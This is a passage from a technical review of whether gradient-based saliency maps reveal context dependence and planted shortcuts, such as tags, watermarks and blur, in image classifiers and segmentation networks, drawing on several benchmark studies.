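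The **input independence rate** uses a change that leaves the output almost the same. Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog, add them to a scene, and adjust them until the network's scores for all classes nearly match those for the scene alone. In one example the scores moved by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9, and the pattern δ still looked like a dog. The rate is the share of images for which

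|g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < 0.1.

In other words, adding the dog should change the saliency of its area by less than 10%.

Vanilla gradients did well on both comparisons between images, so they produced few false positives, but they gave little contrast between the two networks. SmoothGrad improved the contrast. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. It weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients, which yields a coarse map. Integrated gradients clearly highlighted the dog that had no effect on the output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and vanilla gradients gave the dog's area much more saliency in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim relate this to multiplying gradients by the input.

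They also trained ten scene networks on data closer to a planted bias. A dog appeared in every bamboo forest image and, depending on the network, in every image of zero to nine other scene classes. The dog therefore identifies the class when only bamboo forests have one, but is uninformative when all ten classes do. On bamboo forest images without the dog, accuracy was 75% to 81% for the networks trained with dogs in up to six classes and 93% for the other four. With the dog, accuracy was at least 92% for all ten networks.

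Grad-CAM's saliency on the dog followed this loss of accuracy closely, while vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients changed much less. Although the test used ten networks, reliance on the dog fell in one step between six and seven classes, so a method could match this pattern fairly well just by separating the networks into two groups.

### Why the ranking depends on the question

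Suppose that two methods give these average saliencies (the numbers are invented).

| Area and network | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Object, in the object network | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Object, in the scene network | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Scenery behind the object, in the scene network | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Method B has a contrast of 0.15, compared with only 0.02 for method A. But method A correctly gives the object less saliency than the scenery behind it, whereas method B gives it more. Someone comparing a suspect network with a reference model would therefore prefer method B, while someone with a single network would prefer method A to check whether the network relies on a highlighted object as much as the map indicates.

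Scale may explain part of the difference in contrast, because halving every value in a method's maps also halves its contrast score. A map with a few bright pixels among many dark ones has a low average everywhere, so the differences between networks are also small.

The input independence rate would also be 100% for a map that was identical for every image, although such a map would be useless. In a linear network, vanilla gradients are the same for every image. Their good score is therefore more convincing together with their good input dependence rate, on which a constant map would score poorly.

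The assessment of integrated gradients depends partly on the choice to keep only positive values. The dog barely changes the score, so by completeness it must also barely change the sum of all pixels' attributions. Any extra positive attribution on the dog must therefore be offset by negative values on the dog or lower values elsewhere. A map that omits negative values doesn't show this offset fully, and a context map of absolute values would count the negative values as additional importance. The highlighted dog is consistent with the method's mathematics, but it would still mislead anyone looking for the pixels that affected the prediction.

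Rankings of saliency methods have remained unstable in later tests. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common tests, which alter highly ranked pixels and measure the change in the prediction, rank SmoothGrad first for convolutional networks. On the paper's own test, Grad-CAM or FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers, does best. The paper suggests that SmoothGrad highlights pixels scattered across the image, so altering them produces an unnatural image, which may itself change the prediction.

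Yang and Kim expect a method that fails the easier test of pasted objects to fail harder ones, but they do not claim that a method that passes it will also succeed on ordinary photographs. No one appears to have repeated the full benchmark on newer networks. The 2026 watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues gave results for integrated gradients that are consistent with the benchmark's.

### Measuring the share of saliency on the context

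Yang and Kim scored the saliency on an object. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, measured how much falls outside it:

V = ‖(1 − R) ∘ M‖₁ / ‖M‖₁.

R is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so V is the context's share of the whole map. They applied this measure to Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM), FullGrad and guided backpropagation. They did not test vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, so their findings are only indirect evidence about those methods.

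Their photographs came from two collections. ImageNet-9 sorts images into nine broad classes and offers versions with altered backgrounds: black, from another image of the same class, from a random class, or from the next class in the list. They used 3,602 of its images. For the second collection, ImageNet-CS, they used existing object masks to apply artificial fog, snow, motion blur, noise and pixelation to the context only. The context fills more than 30% of the picture in each of its 10,149 images.

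The tests covered several pretrained networks and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9. The accuracies of the convolutional networks measure context dependence without a saliency map.

| Network | Original | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Difference between the two backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 5.8 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-9 | 95.8% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 14.5 points |
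| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 5.3 points |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 points |

The last column is the most informative. Both kinds of edited image contain a pasted object, so errors caused by the pasting should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of a misleading background. A vision transformer, at 5.6 points, was close to the two ResNets trained on more data.

The saliency maps agreed with these accuracies in one comparison. With ScoreCAM, the context's share was above 60% for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for the ordinary ResNet-50, in every version of the images. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that networks trained on more data rely less on context. EfficientNet does not fit this conclusion, because it was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k and its accuracy still fell by an average of 15.0 points when the context changed,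 about as much as the 14.9 points lost by the ResNet trained on ImageNet-9.

In another comparison, replacing the context lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.0 points on average, while fog, blur and the other disturbances lowered it by 2.5. Among correctly classified images, however, the context's share of saliency was about the same whether the background was the original or came from another class. Adhikari and colleagues take this as a sign that the saliency methods cannot identify irrelevant context. The selection of images may also contribute to this result, because the images that a network still classifies correctly on a misleading background are likely to be those with easily recognised objects.

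Misclassified images had context shares about 20% higher than correctly classified ones in ImageNet-9 and 10% higher in ImageNet-CS. The maps explained the network's top prediction, which in a misclassified image is the wrong class. If the background led the network to that class, saliency should be higher there, so this result is mild evidence in favour of the maps.

#### Object size

Adhikari and colleagues expected more saliency to fall on the context when objects were small, because small objects leave more context in the picture. They compared objects filling 30% to 50% of the image with objects filling less than 20%, and found that similar shares of the saliency fell on the context. They conclude that object size has no marked effect on how a network uses context.

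Two pictures can have similar shares of saliency on the context but differ in saliency per pixel. Suppose that the context gets 40% of the saliency in both pictures, and that the object covers 40% of the area in one and 15% in the other. On average, an object pixel then has 2.25 times the saliency of a context pixel in the first picture and 8.5 times in the second. By this measure, the map concentrates much more strongly on the small object.

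Direct tests of size give different results. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut rectangular boxes around ImageNet objects, filled the gaps with plausible scenery, and pasted the boxes at three sizes onto either the filled-in original background or a random one. The results below are for a ResNet-50 with the object in the centre of an image 224 pixels wide.

| Width of the pasted box | Share of the image | Original background | Random background |
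|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 84 pixels | 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |

With the random background, this network lost 77% of its accuracy on the smallest objects and 29% on the largest. Shrinking an object also removes detail, so part of the trend may arise because small, blurry objects are harder to recognise. This is still context dependence, since the network relies more on the surroundings when the object provides less information. In unaltered ImageNet photographs, Fatima and colleagues found only a weak relation. Classes with smaller and less central objects tended to be easier for a network to guess after the object was removed.

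The two studies used different images and varied size in different ways, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But size did matter for the ResNet-50 that Fatima and colleagues tested, so the constant context share does not prove that size is irrelevant.

#### Contexts without information

When Adhikari and colleagues replaced the context with black pixels, the replaced area still received more than 30% of the saliency. The share also stayed high when they used random noise or an average colour, in both convolutional networks and transformers. They had expected a value near zero and regard the result as a fundamental problem with the attribution methods.

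A coarse map could produce such a share merely by spilling over the object's edge. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 typically has only 7 × 7 values for an image 224 pixels wide, so each value covers a block 32 pixels wide. Suppose a map spreads its saliency evenly over a square object 112 pixels wide and a margin of half a block, or 16 pixels, on each side. The marked area is then 144 pixels wide, and the margin makes up 1 − (112/144)², or about 40%, of it. The context's share would therefore be about 40% even if the network ignored the context. Such spillover cannot explain high shares from guided backpropagation, which works at full resolution.

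A black background may itself affect a network's output. The ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 88.1% when the context was made black. Most of that loss may come from missing clues, but a sharp outline against black could also make the network favor a class. A network may therefore respond to pixels that carry no information about the correct answer, and a saliency map that marks those pixels would correctly show what affects the network's output.

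#### The sofa by the lake

*Lost in Context* opens with a photograph of a sofa in front of a lake. A ResNet-50's top prediction was "lakeside", but the Grad-CAM map for that prediction highlighted the sofa. A user who saw only the map would think that the network had used the object and not the scene.

The map may be wrong, but a network can also carry information about the lake to the sofa's position. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how the influence of a visual clue, such as a background, moves through a network. They ran a network on an image and on a copy without the clue. At one layer of the first run, they replaced the values at the clue's original location with those from the copy, then ran the remaining layers. If the class score is 10 with the clue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, the replacement has undone (10 − 7)/(10 − 6), or 75%, of the clue's effect.

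The replacement undid much of the effect in early layers but little in late layers, because by then the clue's influence no longer depended on the values at its original location. A map computed from a late layer could therefore highlight the sofa's position even though the decisive information came from the lake. This is an inference from Wang and Lu's results, and they did not show it for the sofa. The same mechanism would not explain a similar error in vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, which trace the score back to the input pixels.

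### Does the share measure dependence?

The context share shows where saliency falls, but the formula alone cannot show how much the prediction depends on the context, because dividing by the map's total removes any information about strength. If changing either the object or the context would barely affect a very confident prediction, all saliency values may be tiny, yet the context could still get 40% of the total. Sarpong and Commey list a related error from published papers, the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. A context share of 40% likewise does not predict what would happen if the context changed.

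Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared saliency with a direct measure on natural photographs. They collected object masks for about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes and added noise either to the object or to the background. From the accuracy with a noisy background (a_bg) and with a noisy object (a_fg), they computed the relative foreground sensitivity,

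RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where ā is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. A network with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative value means that noise in the background does more damage.

The networks differed widely in relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Moayeri and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps, kept the areas above half the maximum, and measured their overlap with the objects. The average overlap was similar across networks, so the maps did not reveal the differences in sensitivity. They were more useful for comparing classes. The images with the least saliency on the object relative to the background suggested that the networks used water to recognize ships, and twigs and feeders to recognize birds. Noise tests showed that the networks depended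 strongly on the background for both classes.

Adding noise to a region is an imperfect test of whether a network depends on it, because the network may be sensitive to the noise without using the region's normal content. But if noise sensitivity is at all related to context dependence, similar saliency maps are not evidence that two networks depend on context equally.

Maps can still suggest where to test for dependence on context. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), people looked at maps of individual internal features and judged whether each feature belonged to the object or was spurious. Adding noise to the regions shown in the maps then established that a ResNet-50 depended on spurious features in one class. Noise on the spurious regions lowered its accuracy, originally 95.4%, by at least 41.5%, while noise on the object's own features lowered it by at most 4.6%.

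No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients with the same networks' measured dependence on background in natural photographs. The watermark study by Clark and colleagues comes closest, but its watermark could overlap the animal and so was not always context. For all five methods, including integrated gradients, the watermark's presence explained at least 45% of the variation in its relative saliency, while the choice between confounded and balanced training explained at most 3%. The watermark's presence also explained 39% of the variation for an edge filter that had no access to any network.

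Images without the watermark provide a further check, because after confounded training its absence was a clue for "cat", just as its presence was a clue for "dog". A map that reflected the network's use of the watermark should also have marked the spot where the watermark would have been, but saliency there was close to the image's average. Clark and colleagues got equivalent results when they varied the watermark's position.

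Researchers still treat where saliency falls as a sign of a method's quality or of what the network relies on. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares methods by how much of their attribution stays on the object, and reports that SmoothGrad spreads it into the background. Without a test of whether the network depends on that background, readers cannot tell whether the spread is an error or a correct result.

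*A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) uses vanilla gradient maps of ten bird photographs to illustrate that a new training method reduces reliance on the background. The paper scales each map from 0 to 1, so two networks would have identical maps even if one's gradients were ten times as large as the other's at every pixel. The maps can therefore show a shift of saliency towards the bird, but not a general fall in sensitivity.

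*Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a direct test, using a model for images and text whose training rewards saliency on the relevant objects. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost less accuracy when noise was added to the background and more when it was added to the objects. A change in behaviour accompanied the change in the maps, but the training had targeted the maps, so the result does not show that an ordinary network's maps would reveal its dependence on context.

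## Artificial shortcuts in medical and dog-breed classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs to test whether saliency maps would expose a shortcut to someone who did not know it was there. Test accuracy often does not reveal a shortcut, because a network that relies on accidental correlations in the training images still scores well when the test images contain the same correlations (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

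Networks in the study performed three tasks: they sorted hand X-rays into five age groups (from infancy to after puberty), graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and distinguished ten breeds of dog. Adebayo and colleagues tied one of three signals to a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted the tag onto every X-ray from the pre-puberty group and only those. The blur is always context, but a tag or stripe is context only where it does not cover the hand, knee or dog.

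They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, with five random seeds per condition. Each network's spurious score was the share of predictions that the added signal switched to the class associated with that signal. They counted networks with scores above 0.85 as biased and those with scores below 0.1 as normal. A network that followed the tag half of the time belonged to neither group, so the maps only had to separate clear cases.

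### Measuring similarity between maps

The correct saliency map for a biased network is bright on the planted signal and black everywhere else. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with this correct map and with each other.

| Measure | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Biased network, image with the signal | Correct map |
| Unknown signal (CCM) | Biased network, image without the signal | Normal network, same image |
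| False alarm (FAM) | Normal network, image with the signal | Biased network, same image |
| False alarm against the correct map (FAM-GT) | Normal network, image with the signal | Correct map |

All four use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images one small window at a time. For windows a and b, its usual formula is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)).

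Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₐ_b is the covariance of the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. When two windows have the same average and variance, their score is roughly the correlation between their pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues interpret scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale by comparison with unrelated images, which scored below 0.00023 for pure noise and below 0.005 for natural images.

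Unrelated images are a poor baseline if the maps are mostly black, because the formula gives c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂) = 1 wherever both windows are completely black. If the tag covers 2% of the picture, an entirely black map would score close to 0.98 against the correct map without marking anything. Adebayo and colleagues describe the bone-age maps as quite faint, so shared black areas may account for some of the similarity in that task.

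*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) showed a related weakness using artificial maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the unknown-signal measure, while ideal maps scored 1.000 and 0.991. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, however, similarity to the correct map ranged from 0.13 to 0.88 across tasks, signals and methods, so the index was not always close to 1.

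### A visible tag

The similarities to the correct map for images with the hospital tag were as follows.

| Task | Network | Vanilla gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Biased | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Bone age | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Knee | Biased | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Knee | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | Biased | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
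| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can show a biased network's reliance on a visible tag, but that they also mark the tag when the network ignores it. They base the second conclusion on the scores for normal networks, which all exceed 0.4. The gap between biased and normal networks was widest for bone age, where it ranged from 0.09 for vanilla gradients to 0.21 for integrated gradients. In the dog task, the vanilla gradient maps of normal networks resembled the correct map more than those of biased networks did.

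These figures are averages, but a user looks at individual maps. The published standard errors measure how precisely the averages are known and give little information about how much single maps vary. Suppose single bone-age maps vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.15. A user who knew both averages and set a cutoff halfway between them would then classify about 76% of networks correctly from one integrated-gradients map and about 62% from one vanilla gradient map, compared with 50% by guessing.

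Averaging over many X-rays would reduce the scatter. However, a user cannot interpret a score of 0.56 without knowing what score a normal network gets, and computing any score requires knowing where the tag is. The textured-digit test had a similar problem, because integrated gradients also gave high context scores to unbiased digits.

Some of the saliency on the tag may be correct even in normal networks. Their spurious score shows that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but it could still change the class probabilities. A gradient map would reflect that small dependence, and scaling the map for display would hide how small it is.

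No one appears to have repeated the X-ray experiment, but in 2026 the watermark study by Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm for integrated gradients. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes a stricter design that adds a bright pixel to the top-left corner of one class's images only at test time. The network cannot have learned to associate the pixel with the class, so a map that presents it as learned evidence is wrong.

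#### The share of attribution on a planted feature

Zhou and colleagues avoided SSIM and measured the share of absolute attribution that falls in the region F where the planted feature can appear:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. They trained ResNet-34 networks on pairs of bird species after reassigning the labels at random, so that only the planted feature predicted the label. The features were a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must rely almost entirely on the feature, so the share should be close to 100%.

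None of the methods achieved this consistently, including vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues did not test ordinary integrated gradients, but they tested GradientSHAP, a related method that uses many images as baselines. It performed best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. An average pixel inside the region therefore received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside, but 31% still fell on parts of the photograph that could not predict the label.

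The share also failed to track the networks' reliance on the planted feature during training. In this experiment, that reliance must rise as accuracy rises, but the share rose consistently only for GradientSHAP on the watermark. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and feature.

### Blur and colour

Gradient maps did much worse on the blurred background. In the bone-age task, the similarity between the biased networks' maps and the correct map was only 0.21 for vanilla gradients, 0.20 for SmoothGrad and 0.19 for integrated gradients. Scores were no higher than 0.18 for knees and 0.31 for dogs. For blurred hand X-rays, the biased networks' maps were more similar to the normal networks' maps (0.47 to 0.49) than to the correct map.

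The paper's appendix contains a conflicting set of similarities for the bone-age networks trained on blur (0.70, 0.84 and 0.49), under a slightly different label. The two labels probably refer to the same quantity, because the values in the corresponding table for the tag are close to the published known-signal scores. Adebayo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but their conclusion that all methods struggle with blur matches the lower numbers.

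The correct map for blur is also debatable. It marks the whole background, but a network might recognise blur from a few patches. Or it might compare the sharp outline of the hand with its soft surroundings, in which case a map of the outline would be right. A sparse map that falls entirely on the background would also score poorly, because SSIM compares its pattern with an evenly bright area. The low scores therefore show that the maps did not mark the blurred background as one conspicuous region, but they do not show that the saliency lay elsewhere.

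Zhou and colleagues' measure does not require an even pattern, but no method passed it consistently for blur either. They also varied each feature's strength, for example by changing the size of the watermark's letters. GradientSHAP marked the watermark more strongly when it was more visible, but the other combinations of method and feature showed no consistent trend. Maps are therefore least dependable for faint features, which people are also least likely to notice without help.

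A shortcut may also lie on the object itself. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive demonstration from 2022, includes a network that distinguishes cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its maps correctly highlight the face and body, which looks sensible, but they do not show whether the network used shape or colour there. The same limitation applies to context, since a map that highlights a meadow does not show whether the network used its colour or its texture.

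### Partial reliance

Real shortcuts rarely appear in every image of a class. The PAIR demonstration compares networks trained with watermarks on none, half or all of the cat pictures. It squares the vanilla gradients, selects the highest 0.5% of pixels (200 of the 40,000 in a 200 × 200 picture) and counts how many lie in the watermark's rectangle.

When every cat had a watermark in training, most of the selected pixels fell inside the rectangle. When only half did, the maps were much less reliable. They still marked the watermark on most dogs that the network mistook for cats because of it. But when the network labelled a cat without a watermark "dog", few maps marked that area. The demonstration uses a small set of test pictures and reports no summary figures for the three networks, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

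Zhou and colleagues tested partial reliance more systematically, with 120 networks. They varied r, the probability of keeping an original label, from 0.5 to 1. The bird itself is useless for predicting the label when r is 0.5 and can be sufficient when r is 1. To determine how much credit the planted feature should receive, they used the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding features.

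For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the planted feature and a with the bird alone, where a is at most r. Adding the planted feature first raises accuracy by 1 − 0.5, and adding it second raises it by 1 − a. Its value is therefore

½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)] = ½(1.5 − a).

The values of the feature and the bird add up to 0.5, so the feature's share is 1.5 − a, which is at least 1.5 − r. For example, at r = 0.7, the feature should receive at least 80% of the credit.

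Vanilla gradients stayed in this range only for the watermark, and only in images that contained it. GradientSHAP gave the watermark less attribution as r rose, as expected, but did not show this trend for other features. One objection to the test is that a share of accuracy and a share of absolute attribution are different quantities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no standard definition exists for r above 0.5. Still, if a method's maps do not change as the bird becomes a stronger competing cue, they give little indication of how much the network relies on the shortcut.

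### Users who do not know the shortcut

A user who does not suspect a hospital tag may inspect only X-rays without one. The unknown-signal measure covers this case by comparing the saliency maps of biased and normal networks on clean images. For bone-age networks in the tag setting, the similarity was 0.37 for vanilla gradients, 0.39 for SmoothGrad and 0.35 for integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal.

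The similarity scores alone do not establish that the maps could not reveal the bias. On the paper's own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the maps of biased and normal networks looked quite different. A high score would have supported the conclusion directly. With these scores, the conclusion also depends on the user seeing only one network's maps. Without a normal network's maps for comparison, the user cannot tell that a map of a clean hand is unusual.

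Even a user with a normal network for comparison might learn little from the difference, because two normal networks trained from different random seeds can also produce different maps. If the similarity between two normal networks is also about 0.37, the low score between biased and normal networks reflects ordinary variation. If it is 0.8, the difference between biased and normal networks contains information about the bias. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks per condition but did not report the similarity between normal networks.

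#### A study with 200 people

To test the methods on people, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

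| Information shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Biased, not told | Biased, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as "tag". They led participants who knew about possible signals to reject the biased model, with a median rating of 2. With SmoothGrad, the biased model's median rating was 3, neither a recommendation nor a rejection, whether or not participants knew about possible signals.

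SmoothGrad still helped a little. In both groups, participants who saw its maps rated the biased model one point below the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated it as high as the normal one or higher. The biased model's rating was statistically significantly lower with the maps than with predictions alone only in the uninformed group. The maps appear to have raised some doubt without giving people enough reason to reject the model. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which is a coarse measure, and no one appears to have repeated the study.

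#### Reading the maps with a classifier

Cardozo and colleagues instead tested whether the maps contain any information about an unseen shortcut, even if people cannot find it. They trained a classifier to predict from a map whether it came from a biased or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% means that it found no useful information in the maps.

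They used two collections of artificial images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional objects. The signals were a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks from different starting points. They trained the classifier on the maps of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps of the remaining 30, using new images. This design addresses the missing baseline because the classifier has to distinguish the effect of the bias from ordinary variation between networks.

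The results for integrated gradients were as follows.

| Images and signal | All images | Biased class, signal absent | Other classes, signal absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 72% | 86% | 61% |
| 3D objects, square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D objects, stripe | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 3D objects, noise | 99% | 100% | 98% |

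The last column is the most surprising. The images contain neither the signal nor the class associated with it, and Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps of the 3D objects that would identify a biased network, yet the classifier identified almost all the biased networks. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem for integrated gradients, which rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible network, because the classifier only had to separate two groups of similarly trained networks.

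The results support the paper's claim that the maps contain information about the bias, but they do not show how to detect an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from labelled maps of 70 networks with the same planted signal as the test networks. A user would have to guess the shortcut, plant it in dozens of networks and train a classifier on their maps. Cardozo and colleagues do not report whether a classifier trained on the square would recognise a network biased towards the stripe. The classifier may also have relied on properties other than location, such as the overall strength of a map, in which case its success would not help a user locate the shortcut.

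The two 2022 studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues tested what a person can conclude from a map, while Cardozo and colleagues tested what a trained classifier can extract from it. No later study appears to have repeated the classifier experiment on X-rays or photographs. Researchers have since moved towards automated comparison. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) object that most analyses examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for example, although the relevant features are not obvious to people. Achara and colleagues propose correlating attribution maps to find regions that may contain shortcuts.

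### A shortcut missing from the image

A network that relies on a shortcut can make mistakes when the shortcut is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom-right corner of training images with sheep, but not to the test images. The network often labelled the sheep in the test images as cows. For one of these errors, a Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. A user who saw this map would probably conclude that the network had misread the animal and would not suspect that a missing red square had caused the error.

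Bacha and George found the square by making maps of the training images instead. For a training image and a test image, they computed how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, would change with each of the network's weights. They then measured the agreement between these two gradients:

s = cos(∇_θ L(training image), ∇_θ L(test image)),

where L is the loss and θ stands for the weights. A high s means that a training step on the first image would also reduce the loss on the second. The derivative of s with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of the parts that cause this influence, which they smoothed with SmoothGrad. The most influential training images for the misread sheep showed sheep with the red square, and the map of one highlighted the square.

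Researchers tested the influence maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images. They kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels, took one training step on the reduced image and measured the loss on the test image. On average, the loss fell by 0.078, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when they kept 70% of the pixels. This supports the maps in general, but the comparison with Grad-CAM on the sheep rests on a single published example.

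Bacha and George consider Grad-CAM's failure expected, because the square is invisible to methods that analyse only the test image. This claim is too strong for gradients, which can be large in an empty corner if a red square there would alter the prediction. Google PAIR found that maps of its fully biased network generally marked the watermark's usual place even in pictures without one, although they did so less clearly and sometimes missed it completely. Zhou and colleagues also found that the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. They suggest that a network may check for the watermark and default to the other class if there is none, so no particular place contains the evidence for that class.

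### The conditions for finding a shortcut

Gradient maps are most likely to reveal a shortcut if it is small, clearly outlined and present in the inspected image, and if the network relies on it almost completely. An example is a hospital tag or a watermark on every image of a class. Adebayo and colleagues add that, to confirm a suspected signal, the user must choose images that contain it and compute the map for the class associated with it. A map of an X-ray without the signal, or of the score for another age group, may show nothing unusual.

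Under these conditions, a highlighted tag is a good reason to investigate the network, but it does not establish a bias, because normal networks' maps can highlight the tag too. The user can find out whether the network relies on a particular tag by adding it to clean images and checking whether the predictions change.

The absence of a highlighted shortcut is much weaker evidence. Blur and colour can influence a prediction without producing a recognisable mark in the map, and a shortcut the network uses only occasionally may not appear in the images a user inspects. Integrated-gradients maps may still contain traces of such a shortcut, but recognising them required comparison with many networks known to have the same shortcut.

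## Other segmentation tasks and other architectures

Most of the networks tested so far were convolutional, and many were versions of ResNet or VGG. Gradient maps might have failed because of these designs, and might do better on others. One could test this by planting the same context bias in several architectures and comparing the maps. Hoyer and colleagues did this in 2019 with three versions of their segmentation network.

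### The planted texture in three backbones

They repeated the textured-digit experiment, using only the weak bias, after replacing the U-Net's VGG16 backbone with ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, and with MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices. With each backbone, the biased digit's IoU on unbiased images fell clearly below that of the reference model, so all three networks had learned the bias. The drop was smallest with VGG16, which also segmented best without a bias.

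The main findings held for every backbone, so the failures with VGG16 were not specific to it. Integrated gradients detected the bias, while vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad again gave scores that varied with the texture and showed no bias on average. The optimised mask located the texture better than all three gradient methods.

With all three gradient methods, some backbones did give higher context scores than others for every digit, biased or not. Suppose that unbiased digits score 0.3 with one backbone and 0.6 with another, and that a bias adds 0.15 in both. A threshold of 0.4 would separate biased from unbiased digits with the first backbone but flag every digit with the second. A user therefore needs a separate threshold for each architecture, and a reference model with the same architecture as the suspect network. Users also cannot rank architectures by their dependence on context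 from raw context scores.

Hoyer and colleagues do not explain the shift. It may reflect only differences in the networks' confidence, not in how they use context. The comparison covers only convolutional backbones inside one kind of segmentation network. No one appears to have repeated it with a transformer or any other newer design.

For real street scenes, Hoyer and colleagues used only the optimised mask, so their results don't show what gradient maps would have highlighted. They computed the mask for the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on 500 Cityscapes images and added up its values by the class of the pixels underneath. For correctly labelled pedestrians, 3% of the context saliency fell on bicycles, compared with 18% for pedestrians mislabelled as riders. This fits a learned association between bicycles and riders, but nobody deliberately built that association into the training data,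 so there is no known answer to compare the percentages with.

### Tissue around brain lesions

Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) applied pixel gradients to a real segmentation task in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*. They trained and tested a three-dimensional U-Net on brain scans from 687 patients to mark the lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. The network takes both FLAIR magnetic resonance images, in which lesions look bright, and MPRAGE images, in which they look dark.

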